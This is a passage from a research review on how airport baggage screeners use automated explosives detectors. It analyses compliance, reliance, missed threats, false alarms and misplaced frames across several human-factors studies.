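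If that model is literally right, people miss half of the unmarked knives they would have found alone. Someone who finds 80% unaided would find 40% when the aid gives a wrong all-clear. The model may not be literally right, because in the dots experiments a model matched people's overall sensitivity but mispredicted their responses to each verdict. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested directly whether people shift their cut-off too little or defer to the aid on some trials, and a mixture of the two fitted best.

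*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports the same pattern as with knives and dots. When people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, their performance again came closest to the least efficient models. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, changed how the aid displayed its advice and found no change in how much people depended on the aid. McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, notes that users tend to disregard an imperfect aid's advice even when it might help them.

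People also use an aid less efficiently as it gets better. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), people came close to ideal use only when the aid was barely better than chance. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tested 127 participants and found the largest shortfall with the most reliable aid and the hardest task. This appears to conflict with the simulator study, where Huegli and colleagues saw too much reliance on the aid for hard images, but both can be true. A harder task lowers d′, which calls for a larger shift in the cut-off, so people may depend on the aid more than before and still less than they should.

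All these benchmarks require measuring how well people do without the detector, and comparing aided users with the detector alone cannot replace that. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested students on simulated subway baggage and analysed 18 of them, six for each of three levels of detector reliability. With simple alarms from a detector that was right 70% of the time, students reached a d′ of roughly 1.8, about 70% above the detector's own 1.05. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, even users who made perfect use of such a weak detector would need an unaided d′ of at least 1.6 to reach 1.8, so the detector can have added no more than about 0.2. Zhou also excluded a participant whose accuracy fell below the detector's, taking this as a sign that the participant had not understood or followed the instructions, although people in the dots experiments commonly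 did worse than their aid.

### A rough estimate for electronics in bags

The simulator study has no control group, but the models allow a guess at how one would have performed. If screeners followed the detector on a random share of images and otherwise judged for themselves, that share equals the gap in hit rate between framed and unframed bombs, which is 18 percentage points in trays and 28 in bags. Dividing the hit rate on unframed bombs by the remaining share gives an unaided hit rate of 40/0.82 = 49% in trays and 18/0.72 = 25% in bags. If screeners instead moved their cut-offs after alarms and silences in the ideal proportion, though not by the ideal amount, the unaided hit rates are 47% in trays and 27% in bags.

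| | Trays | Bags |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misses on unframed bombs | 60% | 82% |
| Estimated unaided misses, random following | 51% | 75% |
| Estimated unaided misses, shifting cut-off | 53% | 73% |
| Share of unframed bombs missed because of the detector | 7–9 points | 7–9 points |

Under either model, the lack of an alarm raised the miss rate by about the same amount in both groups, and nearly all of the rise from 60% to 82% came from the harder images. The estimate for trays is also consistent with the 14-point ceiling, which the models did not use.

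There are reasons to doubt the estimate. It assumes that framed and unframed bombs were equally difficult to detect, and both models predict more false alarms on framed harmless images than the screeners raised. If screeners had followed frames at random, they would have reported framed harmless images 18 to 28 points more often than unframed ones, but the actual gap was four or five points. Part of the reason may be that a frame shows the screener where to look, which makes a real bomb easier to recognise without making a harmless object more suspicious. In that case, reliance on the detector would explain less of the gap between framed and unframed bombs, and a missing frame would reduce detection by less than seven to nine points.

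The bag group found slightly more knives than the tray group, which is evidence in the other direction. It should have found fewer if cluttered bags made everything harder to see or made screeners more reluctant to report what they saw. The result is what we would expect if screeners relied on the detector only for bombs. But Huegli and colleagues point out that a knife fits into a laptop in only a few places, which makes it easier to recognise than a bomb whose parts blend into the electronics. Screening the same bags without a detector would show which explanation is right.

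## How do reliability, skill and false alarms change how far screeners follow the detector?

The simulator study gave all its aided screeners the same detector, so it cannot show how they would have behaved with one that missed fewer bombs or raised fewer false alarms. In an earlier experiment, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) compared three detectors, testing 122 airport screeners on simulated cabin baggage. The screeners looked for guns, knives, IEDs and bare explosives, but the detectors drew frames only around suspected explosives. A conference presentation, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger's *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task* (2019), seems to describe the same experiment at an earlier stage, with 118 screeners in four groups, one without a detector.

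### Three detectors

Discussions with national aviation authorities shaped the design. Hättenschwiler and colleagues had found in 2018 a strong cry-wolf effect for bare explosives with older machines that showed a single view of the bag. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the authorities wanted to know whether the effect also occurred with multi-view machines, and whether fewer false alarms would help.

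The first two detectors were the pair compared earlier, one modelled on the multi-view machines then in use and the other with a stricter threshold. The researchers thought the strict detector might be worth using despite its many misses, for two reasons. Terrorists have often chosen methods with a low risk of being caught, so a 60% chance of an alarm might deter them. Computer simulations had also suggested that if only about 5% of bags raised a false alarm, a checkpoint could test every alarmed bag for traces of explosive without slowing the queue.

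The third detector was the same as the first but analysed only a quarter of the bags, as if an airport had picked them using information about the passenger and the flight. Over all bags, the first detector's rates of 86% and 20% therefore fell to about 21% and 5%.

| | Multi-view detector | Strict detector | Part-time detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
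| d′ of the detector alone | 1.92 | 1.90 | 0.84 |
| PPV | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unframed images with an explosive (estimate) | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Compliance | 28% | 48% | 32% |

The estimates in the fifth row assume that 8% of all images contained an explosive. The three PPVs are consistent with the hit and false alarm rates only if the actual share was between about 7% and 9%.

Compliance followed the PPV closely. The part-time detector missed nearly four in five explosives, yet screeners accepted its alarms about as often as those of the multi-view detector, which missed one in seven. This makes sense because a screener deciding whether to trust a frame needs to know how often frames are right, and explosives that got no frame don't affect that.

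If explosives appeared in only 1.5% of images, as at a real checkpoint, the PPVs would be about 6%, 15% and 6%, so about 85% of even the strict detector's alarms would be false.

### Crying wolf

Screeners using the multi-view detector dismissed about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives, and so found fewer of these explosives than the detector had marked. Even so, screeners using either of the two better detectors found many more bare explosives than unaided screeners did. They would have found still more by sending every bag the detector marked to be searched, as CASRA recommends whenever the PPV is below 0.5.

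The 2019 presentation proposes that screeners were probability matching, especially on difficult threats, meaning that they accepted about 30% of alarms because they had learned that about 30% were correct. But a screener who judged every frame on its merits, accepting all the correct alarms and rejecting all the false ones, would also have a compliance rate equal to the PPV (the proportion of alarms that are correct). The screeners accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, which rules out their having ignored alarms at random.

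Compliance rose from 28% with the multi-view detector to 48% with the strict one, but a rough calculation suggests that only about seven of those 20 points reflect a greater willingness to believe a frame. Suppose that half of the framed explosives were IEDs, and that screeners using the multi-view detector accepted every correct alarm on an IED and half of those on bare explosives. They would then have accepted 75% of correct alarms, and an overall compliance of 28% implies that they also accepted about 8% of false ones. If they had treated the strict detector's frames in the same way, compliance would have risen to 41% because more of those frames were right. The cry-wolf effect is probably real, since screeners did worse on bare explosives than the detector alone, but the rise in compliance exaggerates it.

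Dismissing alarms also keeps searches down. The multi-view detector raised four times as many false alarms as the other two, but screeners using each of the three detectors sent about the same share of harmless bags to search, only slightly more than unaided screeners did. This matters at a busy checkpoint, where searching 20% of bags would be impractical. However, screeners also dismissed correct alarms for bare explosives along with the false ones.

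### When skill protects against a missing frame

Each group of screeners found between 79% and 88% of IEDs, including the group with the part-time detector, which framed only 21 IEDs in every 100. Even if that group found all 21, it must also have found at least 58 of the 79 unframed ones to reach 79%. It therefore missed at most 27% of unframed IEDs, compared with the 60% and 82% that screeners missed when the bombs were inside electronic devices.

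Some of that difference is unrelated to skill. According to the estimates in the table, an unframed image from the part-time detector was almost as likely to hold an explosive as any other image (6.7% against 8%), so a missing frame gave screeners little reason to relax.

It also matters whether screeners could tell when the detector was switched off. CASRA describes the variation as unpredictable and mentions no indicator on the screen. With an indicator, screeners would have known they had no help with three-quarters of the bags, and finding IEDs in those bags would not show whether they could resist a wrong all-clear. Without one, they could not have distinguished a bag the detector had cleared from one it had never analysed.

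The strict detector is a fairer test, because it framed 61% of IEDs and was never switched off. Of every 100 IEDs, it left 39 unframed, and by the same reasoning screeners in that group found at least 18 of those, or 46%. The true figure may be much higher, because 46% is correct only if they accepted every correct alarm.

The 2025 test by Huegli and colleagues, in which 16 of the 64 IEDs had no frame, gives better evidence. The 99 screeners in the analysis found between 90% and 93% of all the IEDs, depending on the group. Even if they found all 48 framed IEDs, the weakest group missed at most 40% of the unframed ones and the strongest at most 28%.

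That detector was almost identical to the one in the simulator study (its false alarm rate was 7% instead of 9%), so a difference in reliability cannot explain why screeners in the simulator study missed far more. They probably missed more because their bombs were harder to see. In the 2025 test, the researchers merged IEDs into images of ordinary bags, with no laptop or kettle built around them. Other differences also favoured the 2025 screeners. IEDs were almost three times as common in their images, and the researchers excluded seven people with unusually low detection rates.

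Skill makes screeners less likely to miss a threat because the detector did not frame it, as the signal detection calculation from the previous section shows. The ideal user there had an unaided d′ of 1.5 and found 69% of threats alone but only 36% of unmarked ones. With a d′ of 3 and the same detector and costs, the ideal user finds 92% alone and 83% of unmarked threats. Both users draw the same conclusion from a missing frame, but the second gets such strong evidence from the image that it usually outweighs the detector, so this user can report an unmarked threat without trusting the detector any less.

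CASRA attributes the result to confidence. Screeners were more confident in their answers on IEDs than on bare explosives, and earlier research found that confident people give more weight to their own judgement. Whether or not this explanation is right, the protection covers only threats that screeners have learned to recognise and can see in the image, so it is much weaker for bare explosives.

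### False alarms, misses and the two kinds of trust

In theory, false alarms and misses should have separate effects. Joachim Meyer argued that compliance should depend on the PPV, which false alarms lower, and that reliance should depend on the negative predictive value (the share of silences that are correct), which misses lower. If a detector gave many false alarms, a person who reasoned this way would stop believing its alarms but still trust its silence.

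Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*) tested this with 32 students on a task unlike baggage screening. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened on half of the trials. A synthesised voice alerted some of them to these failures.

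One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right on 48 of 80 trials (60%). One of these two aids caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told students in advance which error to expect, and the screen showed after every trial whether their answer was right. The table shows how often students agreed with the aid.

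| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Correct silences | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | none occurred | 93% | none occurred |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | none occurred |
| Prone to misses | 100% | none occurred | 82% | 5% |

Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid agreed less often with its silences, but they responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, as quickly as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). They made omission errors on only 5% of the misses. The gauge had failed on 32 of the 72 trials on which this aid was silent, so they had no reason to trust its silence. The result fits the view that omission errors are mainly a problem with aids that seldom miss.

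False alarms affected both. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, longer than students with no aid (0.91 seconds), probably because they checked the gauge first. Even on trials with no alarm, they kept the target in place with the joystick much less accurately than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they went on watching the gauge. They could safely have ignored it when the aid was silent, because this aid never missed a failure.

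Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The voice alerts themselves may have been distracting. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, because anyone who checks an alarm sees the error at once, while a miss may stay hidden until the trial ends. Repeated false alarms might therefore convince people that the aid is unreliable even when it is silent.

Rice and McCarley reported the same asymmetry in a target detection task in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011). False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. The two kinds of error were equally noticeable, so conspicuousness cannot fully explain the asymmetry. But the asymmetry may not hold for baggage screening. Bartlett and McCarley tried to reproduce it in a simulated version of that task in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*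 (2018), with one aid prone to misses and another prone to false alarms. Participants reported threats faster with the miss-prone aid, but the two kinds of error did not generally differ in their effects on speed or accuracy.

If false alarms do reduce reliance on the detector at checkpoints, screeners would dismiss more correct alarms but would also look harder at bags without a frame, where the extra attention might catch a bomb the detector missed. In the gauge experiment the extra attention was wasted, because the system was always right when it gave no alarm. The overall hit rates from the three-detector experiment combine framed and unframed explosives, so they cannot show whether closer searching of unframed bags made up for any of the dismissed alarms.

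### Screeners compared with students

Most experiments on automated aids use students, so it matters whether professionals respond to a detector in the same way. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students, after excluding one student for poor performance. Each person judged 265 greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid and could choose between no support, a frame around the whole bag and a frame around the suspected object. The aid was right 75% of the time. Its errors were false alarms and miscues, and it always gave an alarm when there was a threat.

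| | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Criterion | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Threat images reported (calculated) | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| Harmless images reported (calculated) | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Compliance | | 76% | | 58% |
| Reliance | | 96% | | 88% |

The aid made students significantly better at telling threats from harmless images but had no measurable effect on screeners' ability to do so. It made both groups more willing to report a threat. The researchers had expected students to follow the aid more than screeners did, but screeners followed it more. They suggest that experienced screeners are better at judging an aid's reliability, since their compliance (76%) nearly equalled its accuracy (75%). They also suggest that screeners use the aid to confirm their own decisions,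 while students use it as a guide.

Screeners' greater skill is a simpler explanation for these figures. Every threat image had an alarm, so compliance on those images was just the share that people reported, and screeners reported more. Reliance was likewise the share of harmless images without an alarm that people correctly passed. Screeners passed 96% of these and students 88%, close to the roughly 94% and 89% of harmless images they passed when working alone. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that professionals trust the absence of an alarm more than students do. It also cannot measure omission errors, because the aid missed no threats. Chavaillaz and colleagues themselves recommend testing an aid that misses some.

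Three of the 15 screeners with access to the aid never turned it on, and the compliance and reliance figures exclude them. Students who rated the aid as more trustworthy also complied more (a correlation of 0.56). For screeners, the correlation was close to zero, as it was in the simulator study.

Misses may still lower screeners' trust ratings. In the 2025 test, screeners rated their trust in the detector at about 3 out of 7, compared with 4.3 on the same questionnaire for screeners using the aid that never missed. Huegli and colleagues attribute the lower score to the misses screeners had seen, but the two tests differed in many other ways, including the threats and the display.

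### Misses that a person finds obvious

The effect of a miss depends on how obvious it is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* takes this point from earlier work, including an experiment that Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson published in 2006. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid, which missed easy-to-see targets for some of them and only difficult ones for others. Those who had seen it miss easy targets disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and their overall performance suffered.

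Explosives detectors can produce this pattern because they sometimes miss an IED that a screener can recognise. A few such misses could make the screener doubt the detector on bare explosives, where its frames are most useful.

Screeners learn that the detector missed a bomb only if they find the bomb themselves or somebody tells them afterwards. Without being told, they never learn about the misses that caused omission errors. If the detector mostly misses bombs that are also hard for people to find, screeners will think it more reliable than it is and have no reason to look more closely.

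### Graded alarms

A detector could also show how sure it is. Zhou gave students a simple alarm, which said "Danger" or "Safe", and a graded one, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Each student had nine seconds per image and judged 100 images with each format, 30 of which contained a knife, gun or other forbidden item.

The graded format could in principle help a good deal with unmarked threats. The most reliable version of the detector, which was right 90% of the time, missed three of the 30 threats. Two were among the nine images labelled "Possible safe" and the third was among the 57 labelled "Safe", so a student could have found most of the missed threats by rechecking only nine images.

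The students did worse with the graded alarm, with a d′ of 1.87 compared with about 2.8 with the simple alarm and 2.56 for the detector alone. At reliabilities of 70% and 80%, the two formats did not differ significantly. The evidence is weak because each reliability level had only six students and Zhou explained only one of three exclusions. The analysis also covers overall sensitivity, speed and trust but not compliance or reliance, so it is unclear whether students ignored the "Possible safe" label or the extra categories confused them on other images.

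Other evidence on graded advice is also discouraging. In Bartlett and McCarley's random-dot experiments, showing the strength of the aid's evidence did not improve performance, and student pilots in the cockpit study did no better with three levels of alert than with two.

Zhou's interviews suggest that reliability itself had a clearer influence on reliance. Students whose detector was right 70% of the time felt they had to check every "Safe" image carefully, while those whose detector was right 90% of the time were willing to follow its advice. About one "Safe" image in six contained a threat in the 70% group, compared with about one in 22 in the 90% group.

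## What happens when the detector marks the wrong object?

A miscue puts the only frame on a harmless object while the threat lies elsewhere in the image. As with no frame at all, the screener gets no help finding the threat, but the miscue also gives them a reason to look away from it. The likely result is attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on the marked spot and overlook what lies outside it. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) lists studies that found this effect in endoscopic surgery, military terrain monitoring and baggage screening. Mammography studies have found similar results.

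### Marking the place or marking the whole image

A miscue can happen only when the display uses a direct cue, which points to a place in the image, as the red frame of an EDSCB does. An indirect cue, such as a coloured border or the word "Target", applies to the image as a whole. Suppose the software mistakes a hairbrush for a knife in a bag that also holds a real knife. With an indirect cue, the alarm is correct because the bag does contain a knife, and the screener still has to search the whole bag. A direct cue would frame the hairbrush, and a screener who checks it may then let the bag through.

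In 2005 the psychologists Juliana Goh, Douglas Wiegmann and Poornima Madhavan compared direct and indirect cues by having students look for knives in greyscale X-ray images of bags. Direct cues helped, especially when the aid was reliable, but according to Huegli and colleagues the students missed most of the knives when the cue pointed to the wrong place. That raw miss rate includes knives they would have missed without any aid. Müller and colleagues cite the same experiment as a case in which indirect cues did not help, because people still searched for the target themselves.

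Goh's doctoral dissertation, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (2005), also looked at what people learn from an aid. Some participants screened luggage images with a green circle around the suspected target, and others with a green border around the whole image. Everyone then worked without an aid in a second session, including a control group that had no aid in either session. People who had used an aid did better in the second session than the control group, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained most. Eye-movement recordings showed that participants with the circle spent longer looking at the target itself, which may have taught them what to look for.

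This suggests that people who rely on an aid can still learn the task, at least over two sessions. People can't learn the same thing from a circle around the wrong object, which may be why the benefit was largest with the more reliable circle. The reliability of the border made little difference to performance.

In a later study, *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018) tested 140 people, 20 of them without an aid. The others used an aid of low or high reliability, with direct cues, indirect cues or a free choice of direct, indirect or no cues. Here too, direct cues gave a clear advantage, in both detection and speed. The free choice brought no benefit because people picked the setting they liked and did not adapt it to the image. Based on overall performance, the researchers recommend direct, highly reliable cues for luggage screening. But if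 most cues are well placed, the average will not show how much the misplaced ones harm performance.

Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, had sixty people look for a knife in bags that appeared for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. With an aid that was right 90% of the time, a cue to the location improved sensitivity more than a "stop" or "pass" verdict did. With an aid that was right 60% of the time, neither helped. The reliable location cue raised the accuracy people reached when they had enough time, without speeding up their processing of the image. This may be because they could check a small area thoroughly. If so, a misplaced cue would lead people to check the wrong small area just as thoroughly.

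The design of the mark involves the same trade-off. Müller and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which Krupinski and colleagues marked areas of radiological images with full circles, dashed circles or a pair of vertical bars. With full circles, people found more targets inside the marked area and fewer outside it.

Direct cues can help beginners even when they often mark the wrong object. Chavaillaz and colleagues compared certified screeners with students, using an aid that made as many miscues as false alarms, which means it misplaced the mark on about 33 of the 132 threat images. Students with the aid still marked the right object significantly more often than students without it. The screeners' gain was too small to be reliable. Participants could turn the marks off, so the comparison does not show what happens when the marks always stay on.

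### A false alarm for explosives in a bag with a knife

In all these experiments, the aid looked for the same things as the person. An EDSCB looks only for explosives, and Huegli and colleagues wanted to know whether its false alarms make screeners miss guns and knives, which they call a spill-over effect.

Each of the 99 screeners in the analysis judged 534 images, in two blocks with a ten-minute break. The images included 64 IEDs, 32 guns and 32 knives, with no more than one of these per bag. Before answering "NOT OK", the screener had to click on the suspicious object. For every screener, the simulated detector framed 48 of the 64 IEDs and raised 32 wrong alarms, but the groups differed in where the wrong alarms appeared.

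| | Wrong alarms on harmless bags only | Wrong alarms on gun and knife bags only | Wrong alarms on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless bags with a frame | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| Guns miscued | 0 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Knives miscued | 0 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Frames in a bag that held some threat | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| IEDs found | 93% | 92% | 90% |

Screeners who had miscues found two to three fewer knives out of 32 (about 8 percentage points) than those whose wrong alarms all fell on harmless bags. The difference was significant for both the miscue-only group (p = 0.04) and the mixed group (p = 0.02). The drop was smaller for guns, probably because they are larger and vary less in shape. Only the mixed group found significantly fewer guns than the group without miscues. The location of the wrong alarms did not significantly affect response times or the number of IEDs found.

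The researchers had told every screener that a frame could be a miscue, with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, but not how often this would happen. Screeners also had 66 practice images with feedback. At the detector's false alarm rate, about four of those had a wrong frame, too few to learn much from.

The scoring probably makes the security loss look larger than it was. A knife counted as found only if the screener clicked on it. A screener who clicked on the framed object and answered "NOT OK" scored a miss, but at an airport that bag would have gone to a search, where a colleague might well have found the knife.

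### Does the frame distract people?

Huegli and colleagues suggest that a screener who examines the marked object and dismisses it may then stop searching. They compare this with a known error in searches for several targets, where people who have found one are more likely to miss another. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) also concludes that false alarms and miscues can distract screeners.

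The group results fit this account only loosely. If a frame did harm only in the image where it appeared, detection should have fallen about twice as much in the miscue-only group, which had 16 miscued knives, as in the mixed group, which had eight. The drop was about the same in both. Under that assumption, an 8-point drop across all 32 knives would mean a 16-point drop on the miscued knives in the miscue-only group and a 32-point drop on those in the mixed group.

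The researchers' explanation is that the miscue-only group adapted. In that group every wrong frame came with a gun or a knife, so a screener who dismissed a frame had good reason to keep looking. In the mixed group only half of the wrong frames came with one, and earlier studies had found that people cope worse with an aid that fails inconsistently. This is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it, and simpler explanations are possible. With about 33 screeners in each group, true losses of ten points and five would be hard to tell apart. The mixed group may also have had slightly weaker screeners, since it had the lowest IED score too, although that difference was well within chance. There was no unaided pre-test to check this.

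A comparison of each screener's hit rates for the miscued knives and for the knives in unframed images would be much better evidence. Huegli and colleagues report one combined hit rate for all 32 knives.

The study also had no group without a detector. The baseline is the group whose knife images never had a frame, and those screeners may already have relaxed a little when they saw no frame. If so, miscues lowered detection by more than 8 points compared with working alone. The extra drop is probably small, because in the simulator study, whose detector made no miscues, there was no sign that the frames made screeners overlook guns or knives.

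The response times are also largely inconclusive. A frame that draws attention away from a knife should delay its discovery, but a screener who gives up early should answer sooner, so the two effects could cancel out. The researchers also used each screener's median time over all knives, and in the mixed group three quarters of those knives had no miscue.

Screeners in the miscue-only group accepted fewer wrong alarms than those in the other groups, which CASRA sees as an encouraging sign that they recognised miscues and adjusted. But the study counted screeners as complying only if they clicked on the framed object and answered "NOT OK". A screener who spotted the gun in a miscued image would click on the gun and so count as not complying, whatever they thought of the frame. Harmless bags contained no gun to click on instead. We would therefore expect lower compliance in the miscue-only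 group even if nobody had adjusted.

### Evidence from simpler searches

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, ran the control that the screener study lacked. They analysed data from 163 people, nearly all recruited online, who looked for a tilted letter T among tilted Ls on a cloudy background designed to resemble breast tissue. A third of the 300 test images contained a T. One group never saw any marks. In the other two groups, a red circle appeared on every image with a T and on half of the images without a T. When there was a T, the circle was around it 75% of the time in one group and 25% of the time in the other.

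| | No circles | Circle usually right | Circle usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found when the circle was on the T | | 89% | 84% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | | 42% | 62% |
| All Ts found | 63% | 78% | 67% |

A misplaced circle cut detection by 21 points for people whose circles were usually right, but made no difference for the others. The circles looked the same in both groups, so a bright red mark alone is not enough to make people miss things. What they have learned to expect of it also matters. On balance, the usually correct circles still helped. Out of every 100 Ts, people found about 19 more on correctly marked images and about five fewer on the others.

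Part of that loss is sensible behaviour. In the group with good circles, 125 test images had a circle around an L, and only 25 of them (20%) had a T somewhere else. In the group with poor circles, 75 of 175 did (43%). Without circles, the chance of a T was 33%. People who have dismissed a usually reliable mark have less reason than usual to go on searching, so it is not surprising that they stop sooner. The researchers told neither group how accurate the circles were, so people would have had to learn this from 50 practice images with feedback and from the test itself.

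A screener with an explosives detector does not have that excuse. If the detector raises false alarms equally often on bags with and without knives, a frame around a lump of cheese is no evidence about whether the bag contains a knife. A screener who decides the object is only cheese should search the rest of the bag as if there had been no frame. Stopping early would be a mistake, though an easy one to carry over from searches in which the mark and the target tend to occur together.

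Müller and colleagues isolated the effect of location more directly. Their participants inspected images of chocolate moulds for faulty bars and always knew whether a simulated AI had classed the mould as faulty. In half of the experiment they also saw a box around the supposed fault. The boxes made people faster. But when the AI correctly reported a fault and the box marked an intact bar, people made more errors than when they had the same verdict without a box. Eye tracking showed that with a misplaced box they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. Individuals differed a great deal. The task is far from airport screening, but misplaced boxes led to more errors even with identical bars in neat rows and no clutter.

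The appearance of the wrongly marked object may also matter. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues gave 120 students an aid whose false alarms marked either objects that resembled a gun or knife, such as a pen, or objects that did not, such as socks. They expected people to dismiss the implausible marks easily, but their summary describes worse performance and more compliance with those marks. Yet they recommend training against the negative effect of plausible marks, so it is unclear which kind did more harm. The false alarms were on harmless bags, so the study is only indirect evidence on miscues. An EDSCB responds to material, not shape, so a screener often cannot dismiss its frame at a glance. Working out whether an organic lump is food takes time, and the screener has 15 seconds for the whole bag.

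### How many knives would this cost at a checkpoint?

The researchers deliberately made miscues common. At a checkpoint, the share of knife bags with a miscue should roughly equal the detector's false alarm rate. If miscues do harm only on the images where they appear, we can scale the result down to that rate, using 16 points per miscued knife (from the miscue-only group) or 32 points (from the mixed group).

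| Detector's false alarm rate | Knife bags with a miscue | Extra knives missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 in 100 | 3 to 6 |
| 7% | 7 in 100 | 1 to 2 |
| 5% | 5 in 100 | about 1 to 2 |

These losses are small compared with the miss rates for bombs in electronics, and they shrink as detectors improve. CASRA recommends CT-based detectors partly for that reason.

Huegli and colleagues expect the effect to be larger in daily work, because threats there are rarer and people search less persistently for rare things. The experiment's design supports this expectation. In the miscue-only group, every bag with a wrong frame contained a gun or a knife, and in the mixed group half did. At a checkpoint, only a few bags in a hundred contain a prohibited article, so screeners who dismiss a wrong frame are almost always right to clear the bag. If screeners in the experiment learned from frequent miscues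 to keep looking, screeners at real checkpoints would learn to stop.

### The IEDs that had no frame

Miscues did not affect IED detection in this test because no image contained both an IED and a wrong frame. But the detector did not frame 16 IEDs, and screeners had to find those by themselves.

The overall hit rates imply that screeners found at least 60% of the unframed bombs in the mixed group, 72% in the group without miscues and 68% in the miscue-only group. If the frames made no difference, screeners found 90–93% of the unframed bombs.

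In the simulator study, where the bombs were inside laptops and kettles, screeners found only 40% of the unframed bombs in trays and 18% of those in bags. Caution accounts for some of the gap between these results and those of the 2025 test. In the 2025 test, one in 28 unframed images held an IED, compared with one in 85 in the simulator study. Across all images in the simulator study, framed or not, one in 24 held a bomb. A screener in the 2025 test therefore had almost as much reason to suspect an unframed bag as a screener in the simulator study would have had with no detector.

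But most of the gap arose because the bombs in the 2025 test were easier to see, with no electronic device built around them. The miscue-only group allows a fairly clean check, because none of its harmless bags had a frame. Its screeners wrongly reported at most 7% of harmless bags. Combined with a hit rate of at least 68% on unframed IEDs, that gives a d′ of at least 1.9, compared with 1.1 for trays and 1.0 for bags in the simulator study.

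Huegli and colleagues also argue that screeners cannot become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. But that share should mainly affect how much screeners trust a frame. Complacency about unframed bags depends more on how often the detector is correct when it draws no frame, and in this test it was correct on 438 of 454 such images, or 96%. The gauge experiment gives their argument some support, because false alarms there also made people check more when the aid gave no alarm.

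## Do screeners search the image less when a detector has already judged it?

When a detector fails to mark a bomb, a screener can miss it by never looking at it, by looking at it without recognising it, or by seeing something suspicious but clearing the bag because there was no alarm. Hit rates cannot show which of these happened. The most direct evidence on search is an experiment in which novices searched slightly less of each harmless bag when an aid had already judged it. Nobody appears to have published eye-tracking data comparing how working screeners search bags with and without a live detector.

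### Three ways to miss the same bomb

We can write the hit rate as a product of three shares:

threats reported = share looked at × share of those recognised × share of those reported

Suppose that a screener without a detector looks at 90% of bombs, recognises 80% of those and reports every bomb they recognise, so they find 72%. With a detector that leaves the same bombs unmarked, they find only 54%. They may have looked at only 67.5% of the bombs, recognised only 60% of those they looked at, or reported only 75% of those they recognised, with the other two rates unchanged. Telling screeners to search the whole bag would help only in the first case.

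Four measures could separate these cases. The table shows how each would change, compared with unaided screening, when the detector is silent.

| Measure | Screeners look less | Screeners look but recognise less | Screeners recognise but defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area inspected | Smaller | Same | Same |
| Eyes land on the threat | Less often | As often | As often |
| Time before answering "no threat" | Shorter | Similar, or shorter if glances are brief | Similar |
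| d′ and criterion | Lower d′, often with a higher criterion | Lower d′ | Higher criterion, same d′ |

The criterion is the easiest measure to calculate, but it is also the easiest to misread. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happened in research on rare threats. When threats are rare, people report a smaller share of them and raise fewer false alarms, which early studies described as a higher criterion. Eye tracking later showed that people were also looking at fewer objects in each image. The bag group's higher criterion in the simulator study could also reflect shorter searches as well as caution.

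The time people take before answering "no threat" is a better guide to when they give up because, as Zhou explains, it depends heavily on their rule for ending an unsuccessful search. The time taken to report a threat measures the search itself more directly. But total response time does not show which parts of the image a screener searched. It is the same for a screener who spends eight seconds studying a red frame as for one who spends eight seconds on the whole bag. The unchanged response times in the 2025 miscue study, and in the simulator study's tray group, therefore do not show that screeners searched as widely as before.

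Eye tracking cannot easily separate a failure to recognise a bomb from a decision to defer to the detector, because the eyes rest on the bomb in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show the same bombs with and without a detector and check whether people report them less often when the detector is silent, despite looking at them equally often. People may also accept an aid's help while still checking it. In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) treated using an automated system and monitoring it for errors as separate decisions. The participants were 253 undergraduates doing a simulated airport screening task.

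### Searching through a small window

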